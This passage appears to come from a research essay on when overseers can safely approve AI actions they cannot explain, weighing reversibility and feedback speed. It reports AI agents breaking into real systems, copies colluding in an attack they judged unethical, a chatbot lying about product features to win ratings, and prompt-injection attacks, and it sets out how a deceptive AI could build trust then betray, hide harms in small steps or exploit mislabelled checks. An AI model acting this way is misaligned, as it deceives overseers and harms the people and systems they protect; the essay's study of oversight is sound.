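Another test compared two ways for an agent to respond when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. One method went back only as far as the first action that conflicted with the new instructions, and the other undid everything and started again. In the main experiment, a separate AI judge rated the results about equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, but the first method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps and the second discarded 11.41. This shows that it is useful to know exactly which actions are reversible,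 but not that people can find out, because the tools were simulated and already labeled for reversibility.

### How reversibility declines with time

Suppose an agent saves a copy of a shared document on Monday and then rewrites one paragraph. On Tuesday a colleague adds a new paragraph further down. On Wednesday the overseer discovers that the agent's paragraph is wrong and restores Monday's copy, which removes the mistake but also deletes the colleague's paragraph.

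Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation with four small text files and three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's later work every time. Restoring it only if nobody had touched it since the agent's edit protected the colleague's work but left the mistake in place. The third method compared the original file, the agent's version and the current one, and removed only the agent's edit. This worked in all four files when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the program could not separate them and left the decision to a person.

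The same problem appeared in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table then deleted that row too. Afterwards the database looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared the two states would have missed the loss.

An action can be reversible when the overseer approves it but no longer reversible when the overseer learns that it was a mistake. Suppose an AI saves a copy of a shared file before changing it, and there is a 10% chance each day that somebody else changes the file. The chance that the overseer can restore the saved copy without losing anyone's work is then 81% after two days, 48% after a week and 4% after thirty days.

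The earlier loss formula assumed that undoing a bad action always added the same loss, 3 in the warehouse example. But drivers and customers would start to plan around the new schedule. If changing their plans back added 0.5 to the loss for each day the schedule had run, a bad schedule that ran for thirty days would lose 30 + 3 + 15 = 48 instead of 33, and the break-even probability would fall from 23% to 17%. A short feedback lag therefore matters more than it did under the original formula.

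### Surroundings that change the answer

The same action can be reversible in one setting and irreversible in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the tab without saving, and then reopened it with the browser's command for doing so. Text from a simple text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text from a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. When the page saved every change on the computer as the user typed, reopening the tab recovered the text in every browser.

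They also found an exception to one of their R1 labels. Programmers often use a tool called Git to save versions of their code, and can normally undo a save without losing anything. However, when the agent saved partway through combining two versions, the documented way of undoing the save restored the files but lost the record that the combination was unfinished.

These tests show that an overseer can learn a good deal by rehearsing the recovery first. A team could make the change on a copy of the system, undo it and see what is missing. This is much harder for actions that involve people outside the team, since nobody can rehearse how a customer will react. The tests were small, used invented files and were chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't measure how often recovery fails in practice.

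Sometimes people are wrong about whether an action can reach the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, and that Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments run by third parties. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. Breaking into a simulated computer does no lasting harm, so anyone classifying the models' actions beforehand would probably have called them reversible.

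### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

Suppose a company has a file and one backup. An agent makes two requests, first to delete the file and then to delete the backup. Deleting the file is reversible because the backup exists, and deleting the backup is reversible because the company can make another from the file. If an overseer judges each request separately and approves both, the company will lose the data. The overseer can avoid this by judging the second request only after the first deletion has happened, when the backup is clearly the last copy.

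Information can leak in a similar way. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and opening a web page usually changes nothing either. But a web address can contain text, so an agent that has read the file can put its contents in an address and send them to whoever runs the website, and that disclosure can't be undone.

Waghmare and Sufi built a safeguard for this case. Once an agent has read data during a session, the safeguard treats any action that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In 949 of these runs, attackers had hidden instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of those.

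The safeguard would have requested approval before the harmful action in all 29 runs. A simpler test, which requests approval whenever an agent writes or changes something, would have done so in only 18. The extra protection seems to add little burden, since the safeguard would have made 1,904 requests across 1,209 ordinary runs, compared with 1,895 for the simpler test.

However, the result depends on a single assumption, that visiting a web page is not ordinary reading. Such a visit was the harmful action in all 11 additional cases. When visits counted as ordinary reading, the system caught 18, the same number as the simpler test. The results also exclude the 18 successful attacks that could not be traced to an action. Because the study only replayed old recordings, it can't show whether a person would have refused the requests or what the agent would have done next. The safeguard deals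 with reading followed by sending, so it would not help with the file and its backup.

The time needed to undo changes can also add up. If an agent makes 500 changes and each takes two minutes to reverse, reversing them all takes almost 17 hours. An overseer could limit how many changes an agent may make before somebody checks the earlier ones.

### Working out the recovery before the action

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. For each tool, a person first writes down which other tools reverse its effects and under what conditions. When the agent proposes an action, the program checks the current state of the system, searches for a series of steps that would undo the action and scores the result from 0 to 1. Exact recovery scores at or close to 1, compensation scores less, and an irreversible action scores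 0. In the experiments, the program refused any action that scored below 0.80.

A score of this kind gives an overseer more information than a label, because the recovery plan shows what the score is based on. The overseer can read the plan and notice, for example, that it relies on a refund the company no longer offers. But the program never carries out or simulates the plan, and Kang and colleagues stress that a plan does not prove that recovery will succeed.

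Turning reversibility into a number can also hide a decision about how much loss is acceptable. In one set of 979 approved plans, 316 relied on compensation and scored either 0.855 or 0.81. All 316 passed the limit of 0.80 but would have failed a limit of 0.90. An overseer following the rule would have refused them, because a cancellation fee is a loss that remains after the cancellation.

A plan with several steps receives the score of its lowest-scoring step. This works well when one step is clearly irreversible, since the whole plan then scores 0, but less well when every step is slightly doubtful. A plan with ten steps that each score 0.9 also scores 0.9, but if each step had an independent 90% chance of working, all ten would work only about 35% of the time. The scores are not meant as probabilities, but an overseer could easily read them that way.

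Kang and colleagues tested the program with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task completion scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher at the airline, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the shop, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, the program most often blocked returns of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately want.

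Even the gains at the airline may not come from recognising reversibility. In a separate test with one model, the researchers removed the information about how to undo airline actions, so the program refused nearly every change. The model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The researchers conclude that they have not shown any benefit beyond cautious refusal. They measured completed tasks, not harm prevented, so the experiment can't show whether the refusals made anyone safer.

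### Leaving the judgement to the agent or the user

Developers could instead let an agent decide when an action is irreversible enough to need permission. In *DelegationBench*, ten AI models judged proposed actions in short scenarios. When an action was made irreversible, the models chose to go ahead without asking less often, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model. All ten therefore responded to reversibility, or to something that changed along with it. A review found that 13 of the 24 scenario pairs about stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way.

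The same test also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two settings differed in several respects, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the cause is unclear. Even so, an overseer shouldn't assume that a model will stop before taking an irreversible action just because it can recognise one in a questionnaire.

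Written rules helped a great deal. Three of the models also handled cases in which an explicit policy determined the right decision, with accuracy between 97.3% and 100%. This is a good reason to give an agent the rule in writing. However, these cases also supplied the facts that the policy depended on. A real agent may not know whether a backup exists or who else is using a file, and a written rule doesn't supply that information.

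People who use agents at work often judge by the type of action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read than to grant it other permissions. For deleting files, 69.2% were less willing and 23.4% said they would never allow it. These habits are sensible but imprecise, since deleting a file that has a good backup does less damage than letting an agent read a secret and pass it on.

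Some practitioners did think about recovery. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the computer's entire C drive, relied on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a permission request state whether the user can reverse the action and how, with a stronger warning if recovery would be difficult. Waghmare and Sufi's work suggests adding details such as where the saved copy is, who has the authority to restore it and what would make the recovery fail. For the shared document, the request could warn that restoring the copy will erase anything colleagues have added since it was saved.

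Such warnings help only if people read them. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so actual attention may well be lower. Treating every doubtful action as irreversible therefore has a drawback. The agent will ask more often, and users used to approving harmless requests may approve an irreversible one without noticing.

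## Whether an early check reveals a bad action

The rule requires fast feedback as well as reversibility. "Fast feedback" can mean that a result arrives soon, that the result would be different for a good action than for a bad one, or that somebody notices the result and traces it to the action that caused it.

The rule needs all three. In the earlier warehouse example, an AI proposed an odd delivery schedule that the managers could judge after two days, say by counting late deliveries. If the schedule saves time by having drivers leave parcels out in the rain, the managers will get the count promptly and it will look excellent. If deliveries do run late but nobody opens the report, the managers will keep the schedule. If they hired new drivers in the same week, they may blame the delays on the new drivers.

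### How reliable the check has to be

The break-even calculation for the schedule assumed that the managers always discover a bad one after two days, when it has lost 5 (in thousands of pounds). Suppose instead that their check catches a bad schedule with probability d, and that a bad schedule they miss stays in place long enough to lose 200. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. The expected loss from a bad schedule is then

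L = 5 × d + 200 × (1 − d)

A good schedule still gains 10, so the break-even probability is 10 / (10 + L).

| Chance that the check catches a bad schedule | Expected loss if the schedule is bad | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 67% |
| 98% | 8.9 | 53% |
| 90% | 24.5 | 29% |
| 50% | 102.5 | 8.9% |
| 20% | 161 | 5.8% |

An overseer who thinks the schedule is 5.9% likely to be bad can accept a check that catches only slightly more than a fifth of bad schedules. One who puts the chance at 54% needs a check that catches more than 98% of them. People who disagree about an AI's honesty will therefore agree to try the schedule only if the check is almost perfect.

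A check can easily be worse than it seems, because several things have to go right. Suppose 90% of bad schedules raise the number of late deliveries, the managers notice 90% of those rises, and they trace 90% of the rises they notice to the schedule. They will catch only 73% of bad schedules, and the break-even probability will be 15%. False alarms also lower the break-even probability. If a check that caught 90% of bad schedules also led the managers to withdraw a fifth of the good ones, at a loss of 3 each time, the average gain from a good schedule would fall from 10 to 7.4 and the break-even probability from 29% to 23%.

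A slower check is sometimes better. Suppose the warehouse normally has about 100 late deliveries a day, give or take 10, and a bad schedule adds 5. Nobody could pick out the extra 5 on a single day. Over sixteen days, the daily average would normally vary by only about 2.5, so a rise of 5 would stand out.

Suppose a check after two days catches 60% of bad schedules and a check after ten days catches 95%. If the managers wait for the later check, each bad schedule they catch causes a loss of 13 instead of 5. But the expected loss from a bad schedule falls from 83 to about 22, because they miss far fewer.

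### Quick results that miss what matters

Companies often ask customers to rate a chatbot as soon as a conversation ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings by training small language models to advise shoppers in a simulated marketplace. The chatbot could see every product's features, while the shopper, played by a larger model, had to ask about them. The shopper then bought one of three products or nothing.

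Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the shopper's requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. For example, if the cheapest suitable television cost 400 and the shopper paid 500 for another suitable one, the score was 400 / 500 = 0.8.

When the chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, the ratings rose during training while the shoppers' actual scores fell below zero. For example, one shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it. In another version, shoppers saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out before they rated the conversation. Ratings and scores then rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K.

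The immediate ratings gave faster feedback, but they measured how good the purchase sounded. Liang and colleagues explain that a customer who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. If the simulator isn't given what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't influence the simulated outcome of a particular purchase.

In the earlier loan experiment, by contrast, judging by outcomes brought reward hacking back, but the score was faulty and the agent could influence the outcome. The marketplace score correctly measured what the shopper needed. Judging by outcomes seems to help when the measure is correct and the AI cannot distort it.

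Liang and colleagues used models as the shoppers and judges in their main experiments, but they report that a study with human participants also favoured the hindsight method. The outcomes were unusually easy to simulate because a table of features showed whether a television had 8K. Nobody has such a table for a five-year research strategy, and a simulator that was wrong about the strategy would mislead the overseer even if the AI had no influence over the simulator.

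A check can also pass work that is right only by luck. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology laboratory that asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the agent's figures fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

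Repeating the check on different data would probably have exposed the shortcut. If a single fly came close enough to the group average to pass in 30% of datasets, the agent would pass three independent tests less than 3% of the time. Repetition helps less when the check can't detect the fault. For another task, the lead researcher's quick test was to plot the positions of a fly's left and right front legs and see whether they alternated, as they do in walking. This would reveal some serious errors. But if the agent confused a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one, every label would move by one video frame and the plot could still look right, however often he drew it.

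### When experience makes people better judges

Even a good measure needs somebody to interpret it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when experience produces sound judgement and when it produces only confidence. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements were often wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They concluded that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the field is and whether the expert has had a real opportunity to learn its patterns. The expert's feeling of certainty is not a reliable guide to that quality.

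One of their examples resembles an AI's unexplained action. Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature and a few the opposite of those in adults. A doctor who ignored warnings the nurses couldn't explain would have lost valuable time, and the blood tests soon showed whether the nurses were right.

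Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about individual candidates. He called this the "illusion of validity". An overseer could likewise remain confident in their judgements of an AI's proposals, even after seeing evidence that their earlier judgements were worthless.

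Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also hold that people need immediate and accurate feedback to develop expertise, and that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if people learn the right lessons from its feedback and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or misleading. One of his examples of a wicked environment involves an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

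By these standards, an AI's server settings are probably a fairly kind environment for an overseer, and its research strategies are a wicked one. The rule also makes feedback one-sided, because an overseer sees what happens after approving an action but usually doesn't learn what a refused action would have done. *Expertise*, an online chapter on decision-making, points out that recruiters and university admissions officers also rarely see how their choices perform. An overseer could correct for the missing feedback by occasionally trying a refused action on a small scale or on a copy of the system.

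People also apply their own standards inconsistently. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, the researcher built a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula applies the same weights every time. An overseer can gain some of this consistency by writing down, before approving an action, which result will count as a failure.

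### Blaming the wrong decision

People can see a bad result, try to correct it and change the wrong thing. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. The player made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then saw a final score. The analysis covered 26 people, who each played six test games.

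Scores depended mainly on when players sent out their defenders. Players who sent them late and a few at a time tended to do better, although the defence adviser favoured sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after a bad game players often kept the same defence and delayed their attack. They did this much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated losing with too little defence, so they held aircraft back without reconsidering how they used their defenders.

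The experiment doesn't show that the delay caused this mistake, because no group played with immediate results for comparison. Players could also follow the score during the game, so the feedback was only partly delayed. The researchers inferred whom players blamed from what the players changed, but a player may have delayed an attack for some other reason. The result is still a useful warning, since an overseer of several AI systems would face many more decisions than these players did.

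An overseer can trace causes more easily by testing an action on part of the system. The warehouse managers could use the new schedule on half of their routes, chosen at random. If deliveries got worse only on those routes, the schedule would be the likely cause, even if other things had changed across the warehouse that week.

Allowing only one unexplained action at a time would also help, but it would be very slow. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, the rule would allow 7,267 unexplained ones. If each had to wait two days for the previous one's result, they would take almost 40 years. Actions in separate parts of an organisation could run at the same time, but many that affect the same customers or software could not.

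### An undo option that nobody knows to use

Being able to undo an action doesn't help a user who doesn't know that anything went wrong. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents tell people what they need to know. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent's search finds two reservations under that name but displays only one. The agent could look at the other reservation or ask which one the user means. Under the paper's proposed standard, it could also cancel the one it sees, as long as it tells the user about the doubt while the cancellation can still be undone.

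The researchers gave 13 AI models a version in which the action was reversible. According to the tool's description, the user could undo the action at any time, and the agent had a second tool to undo it. Some models that had held back from a permanent action became much more willing to act. For example, when the search tool returned only the first match and this limit was in its description, three models acted 29 to 38 percentage points more often.

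Of the 12 models that acted when the search reported a second match, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who learns only that the agent cancelled a reservation has no reason to restore it. If the agent cancelled the wrong one, its owner may find out at the airport, after somebody else has bought the seat. In the warehouse, if managers relied entirely on the AI to report bad schedules and it reported half of them, their break-even probability would be 8.9%, even though they could restore the old schedule at any time.

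These were 13 older models working with invented records. The researchers detected disclosure by searching the final message for words such as "both" and "another". The three newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did not take the reversible test. When the action was permanent and the search reported a second match, these three always looked at both records and never took the action.

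Better models may therefore solve part of this problem, but they can't report a doubt they have no reason to have. When the search showed only one reservation and gave no sign of another, the same three models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, the agent can't act less often when two match unless it first asks the user. Similarly, an overseer can't catch a bad action with a check that gives the same result for good and bad actions.

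In another test, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 older models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whether it was the right one. Requiring a matching street address before the search tool revealed any account prevented these errors. The agents completed about as many tasks as they had without the second customer, as long as the user knew the address and gave it truthfully. Checking before the action worked better than an undo option would have, because nobody had to discover the mistake afterwards.

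Full records of what an agent did are often too long to help an overseer catch a bad action early. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about half an hour. They recommend that developers show users the few signs that would reveal a serious failure while there is still time to act. Choosing those signs requires some idea of how the action could fail, which an overseer who doesn't understand the action may lack.

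### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some actions are much easier to check than to understand. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this "easy verification" and give the examples of protein folding and mathematical proofs, where people can confirm that an AI's answer is correct without working out how it found it. The rule suits such cases best because the overseer doesn't need an explanation.

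An easy check can still be slow, and it covers only what it tests. A computer can check each line of a proof written in a formal language, and a valid proof will not turn out to be false years later. Scientists can compare a predicted protein shape with a measured one, but the measurement may take months. Even if the prediction is correct, a drug designed around that shape may be unsafe.

The opposite is "shaky verification", where people can make something before they can check it properly. Catalini and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, which chemists produced before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. The drug was a sedative, so patients could tell the same night whether it worked. It also injured unborn children, but nobody could see the injuries until the children were born months later. Doctors did not connect the injuries with the drug until 1961, about four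 years after it went on sale in West Germany.

Thalidomide's benefit showed quickly, but its harm took longer to appear. An overseer who considers only an action's intended effect may misjudge how soon they can check it. The rule won't offer much protection unless the feedback lag is defined as the time until the slowest serious harm would appear.

Long lags also make checking expensive. In the simplest version of the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cost of checking a task equals the checker's wage multiplied by the feedback lag and divided by the checker's stock of experience. All else equal, a check with a five-year lag would cost about 900 times as much as one with a two-day lag. Catalini and colleagues assume this formula and did not measure it. They argue that part of the cost comes from paying an expert to take responsibility for an outcome that may go wrong years later.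 In fields such as corporate strategy, they expect people to be tempted by quick substitutes such as quarterly figures, which an AI can learn to improve while the real failure stays hidden.

### Using a quick measure in place of a slow result

A quick measure can reasonably stand in for a slow result if it has predicted that result in enough similar cases. The officer training school checked this by comparing Kahneman's assessments with the candidates' later performance, and found that the assessments were useless. A laboratory could check whether early results in finished research programmes had predicted success. This is harder for an approach that no scientist would have chosen, because there may be no similar programmes to check.

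Some measures are better at revealing failure than at confirming success. For example, if a plot of a walking fly's steps doesn't show its legs alternating, something is wrong with the analysis, but the analysis may still be wrong even when they alternate. An overseer can use such a measure to stop an action early without treating a good result as proof that the action was sound.

A measure that has worked before may stop working once an AI learns to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose an AI proposes 100 research approaches, of which 20 are good, and a short pilot passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 16 good and 16 bad approaches pass, so half are good. If further training on pilot results taught the AI to design bad approaches that passed 60% of the time, 48 bad ones would pass along with the 16 good ones. Only 25% of the approaches that passed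 would then be good, slightly more than the 20% that were good before any pilot.

An overseer can also keep checking after the first result. Suppose the managers' two-day check catches only 60% of bad schedules, but a different check after thirty days catches 90% of those that remain. A bad schedule loses 33 if it is caught on the thirtieth day and 200 if it escapes both checks. Adding the second check reduces the expected loss from a bad schedule from 83 to about 23 and raises the break-even probability from 11% to 30%. The second check helps only if the managers can still restore the old schedule after thirty days.

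## What a deceptive AI can still gain under the rule

In most of the examples so far, the bad actions were accidents. A deceptive AI that knew the rule would choose actions that seemed to meet both conditions but still did harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose such an AI gains whatever the overseer loses.

### Why a good record can be worth building

Economists have studied the same problem with human advisers. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Advisers can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and sometimes from exploiting that reputation later. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, explains that in Sobel's model an adviser whose interests are opposed to the decision-maker's will sometimes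 tell the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lie to exploit it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern in this literature as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

Suppose a disloyal adviser expects to advise a client on four decisions, with stakes of 1, 5, 25 and 1,000, and the client will stop listening after the first lie. Lying about the first decision would gain 1 and lose the chance to gain 1,000. The adviser therefore tells the truth about the first three decisions and lies about the fourth. If the client never relies on the adviser for anything above 25, the most the adviser can gain from a lie is 25.

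An overseer who defers to an AI because of its record gives the AI the same incentive. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the earlier formula for judging an unbroken record, an overseer who has seen n successes can justify risking a loss of up to G × (n + 1) on a proposal that would gain G. When G is 10, each success raises the acceptable loss by 10, so it reaches 100,010 after 10,000 successes. The AI could build that record on tasks worth very little.

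Under the rule, a good track record does not make larger risks acceptable. The overseer refuses an unexplained proposal to destroy the contracts no matter how often the AI has been right, and an unexplained delivery schedule can lose only about 5 if the managers catch it after two days. The rule therefore blocks any single decisive act that an AI justifies with reasons nobody can see.

The rule does not prevent a deceptive AI from using a false but convincing justification to take a decisive action, because it covers only actions that the overseer cannot explain. Some of the 25 bad proposals that seemed to have a good reason in the earlier example could be irreversible. An overseer could reduce this danger by having people confirm the reasons for any irreversible action without the AI's help.

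Suspicion can also make a good adviser less useful. In Morris's model, a good adviser wants the decision-maker to keep listening, while a bad one always pushes for the same decision. Recommending that decision lowers an adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be right, because bad advisers recommend it more often. If good advisers care enough about their future influence, they avoid that recommendation so often that the advice becomes worthless.

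If an overseer lost trust in an AI after every strange proposal, a loyal AI would have a reason to propose only ordinary actions. The rule should reduce this problem, because the overseer can try a strange but reversible action without first deciding whether the AI is loyal.

### Starting small and letting the stakes grow

An overseer may want to begin with small risks and accept larger ones as the AI proves itself. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied partners who are unsure of each other's intentions. They set the stakes together, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, explain that a bad partner in this model prefers to betray, which harms the other partner and ends the relationship. A good partner prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. If the stakes start small, two good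 partners can cooperate indefinitely.

In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, the partners commit beforehand to how the stakes will change. Good and bad partners then reveal themselves quickly, and two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first.

Whether a deceptive AI would reveal itself early depends on how fast the stakes grow. Suppose its developers have a 20% chance of replacing it between one decision and the next. If the stakes grow by 10% each time, waiting is worth only 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as much as betraying now, so the AI gains more by betraying while the loss is small. If they grow by 50%, waiting is worth 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much, so the AI gains more by behaving well until the stakes stop growing.

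Atakan and colleagues' own model is closer to an overseer and an AI. One party has information, and the other uses it to make decisions but may secretly be biased. Both see the outcome after each decision. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes grow over time, because a biased decision-maker behaves well now only if there is enough to gain later. If the possible conflict is small, the stakes shrink.

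In one example, a decision-maker who is 90% likely to be biased makes ten decisions. The stakes quadruple each time, so the last decision accounts for about three quarters of the total. A biased decision-maker behaves perfectly for the first six decisions, which together account for only about 0.4% of the total. Those six decisions provide no evidence about bias, because an unbiased decision-maker would behave the same way. Even after nine perfect decisions, the probability of bias has fallen only to 50%.

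This is a strong argument against relaxing the rule merely because an AI has behaved well at low stakes. It assumes the AI plans ahead and cares about later gains, since an impatient one would betray early and be caught. Some evidence also suggests that starting small works between people. Atakan and colleagues describe experiments with a two-round cooperation game whose results supported the theory that starting small gives players the best payoffs. When players could set the stakes themselves, they chose to start small.

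If the overseer never relaxes the rule, a patient AI gains nothing by waiting for a chance to take a larger unexplained action. The AI may still expect people to relax the rule eventually because of competition or convenience. Until they do, the overseer benefits from the AI's good behaviour.

### Harms too small to notice

The rule relies on somebody noticing a bad action while it can still be undone, but each action may do too little harm for anyone to notice. Suppose the warehouse's AI makes 20 small changes a week, and each one costs the firm £10 a day. No manager would notice a £10 loss among the ordinary ups and downs of the business. After a year, the 1,040 changes would be costing £10,400 a day, and the total loss would be about £1.9 million, nearly twice what the firm could lose if the contracts were destroyed.

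A deceptive AI can also hide larger harms among honest mistakes. If 5% of a loyal AI's proposals turn out badly, an overseer who checks 100 of them should expect five bad ones, give or take two. Two deliberate failures would bring the total to seven, which a loyal AI could easily reach by chance.

When Christiano defined the low-stakes setting, he imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in small steps over thousands of days. He warned that AI could still cause enormous trouble there if people could not understand what it was doing, because the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". His low-stakes bound does not protect against harms that developers do not recognise.

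An overseer can catch some of these harms by measuring their total. The firm could keep the AI's changes out of a few similar warehouses and compare those warehouses with the rest. A total difference of 10.4 a day would be much easier to detect than the 0.01 from a single change. The firm could also limit how many unexplained changes are in effect at once. With a limit of 100, the total harm from changes of this size could not exceed 1 a day.

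A comparison helps only with what people measure. It would not reveal that the staff were gradually losing the ability to run the warehouse themselves unless somebody tested for it.

### Many copies failing at once

A firm with 1,000 warehouses might run a copy of the AI in each. If every copy proposed a new schedule on the same day, an overseer reviewing each proposal separately could find that a bad one would lose the firm only 5 before the first check. If all 1,000 were bad, the firm would lose 5,000 by then.

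When the overseer thinks each schedule is 5.9% likely to be bad, the average gain from approving all 1,000 is about 9,100, whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are unrelated, about 59 schedules will fail and the firm will lose about 295 on them. If the copies all succeed or all fail together, there is a 5.9% chance that all 1,000 schedules fail and the firm loses 5,000. A firm with only 2,000 in reserve would then go bankrupt before its managers could restore the old schedules. If bankruptcy cost the firm 200,000, approving all 1,000 would lose about 2,400 on average, even though each approval looked worthwhile on its own.

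The rule wrongly assumes that people will still have the means to undo a mistake when many happen together. Copies of one model are likely to share its faults, and deceptive copies could also fail together on purpose.

An incident in July 2026 shows how closely related the failures of AI agents can be. METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks as part of an evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack.

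Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but thought it would help the group. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which may partly explain why they joined so readily.

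Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This matters for Sobel's argument, which relies on an adviser losing future influence after a lie. A copy that expects to be shut down soon has little influence to lose, and the other copies keep theirs if the overseer blames only the one that acted. It would be safer to treat all copies of a model as one adviser and stop deferring to all of them when one is caught lying.

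An overseer can limit the damage by capping the total loss that all the copies together could cause within one feedback lag. With a cap of 500, 100 warehouses could try their new schedules at a time, so introducing them everywhere would take 20 days instead of two. A deceptive AI could behave well in the first 900 warehouses and fail in the last 100, but the firm would lose only 500. This works only if the AI cannot change the first 900 schedules again without approval. A cap within one firm also doesn't cover copies of the same model in other firms, which would need a shared limit.

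### Actions that look more reversible than they are

People sometimes mistake an irreversible action for a reversible one, and a deceptive AI can look for those mistakes. We earlier calculated how likely such a mistake could be before the managers should refuse. That calculation assumed the mistake was equally likely whether the AI's proposal was good or bad.

Suppose 1% of the actions on the overseer's reversible list would actually lose 1,000, while the rest would lose 5. If bad proposals came at random from the list, a bad one would lose about 15 on average, and the break-even probability would be 40%. But a deceptive AI would choose from the mislabelled 1%. If half of all bad proposals came from there, the average loss from a bad one would rise to about 500, and the break-even probability would fall to 2%. The overseer should then refuse, even though 99% of the list is labelled correctly.

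The overseer therefore needs labels that the AI does not supply and cannot influence. The people who make them should also search for the mistakes that would do the most damage, because a list that is accurate on average can still contain errors that a deceptive AI could exploit. Before allowing an action that would be very harmful if its label were wrong, they could rehearse the recovery and keep the necessary backup where the AI cannot reach it.

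### Influence over the check

The rule assumes that a check's result depends on whether the action was good. An AI that can influence the check can pass it without improving the action.

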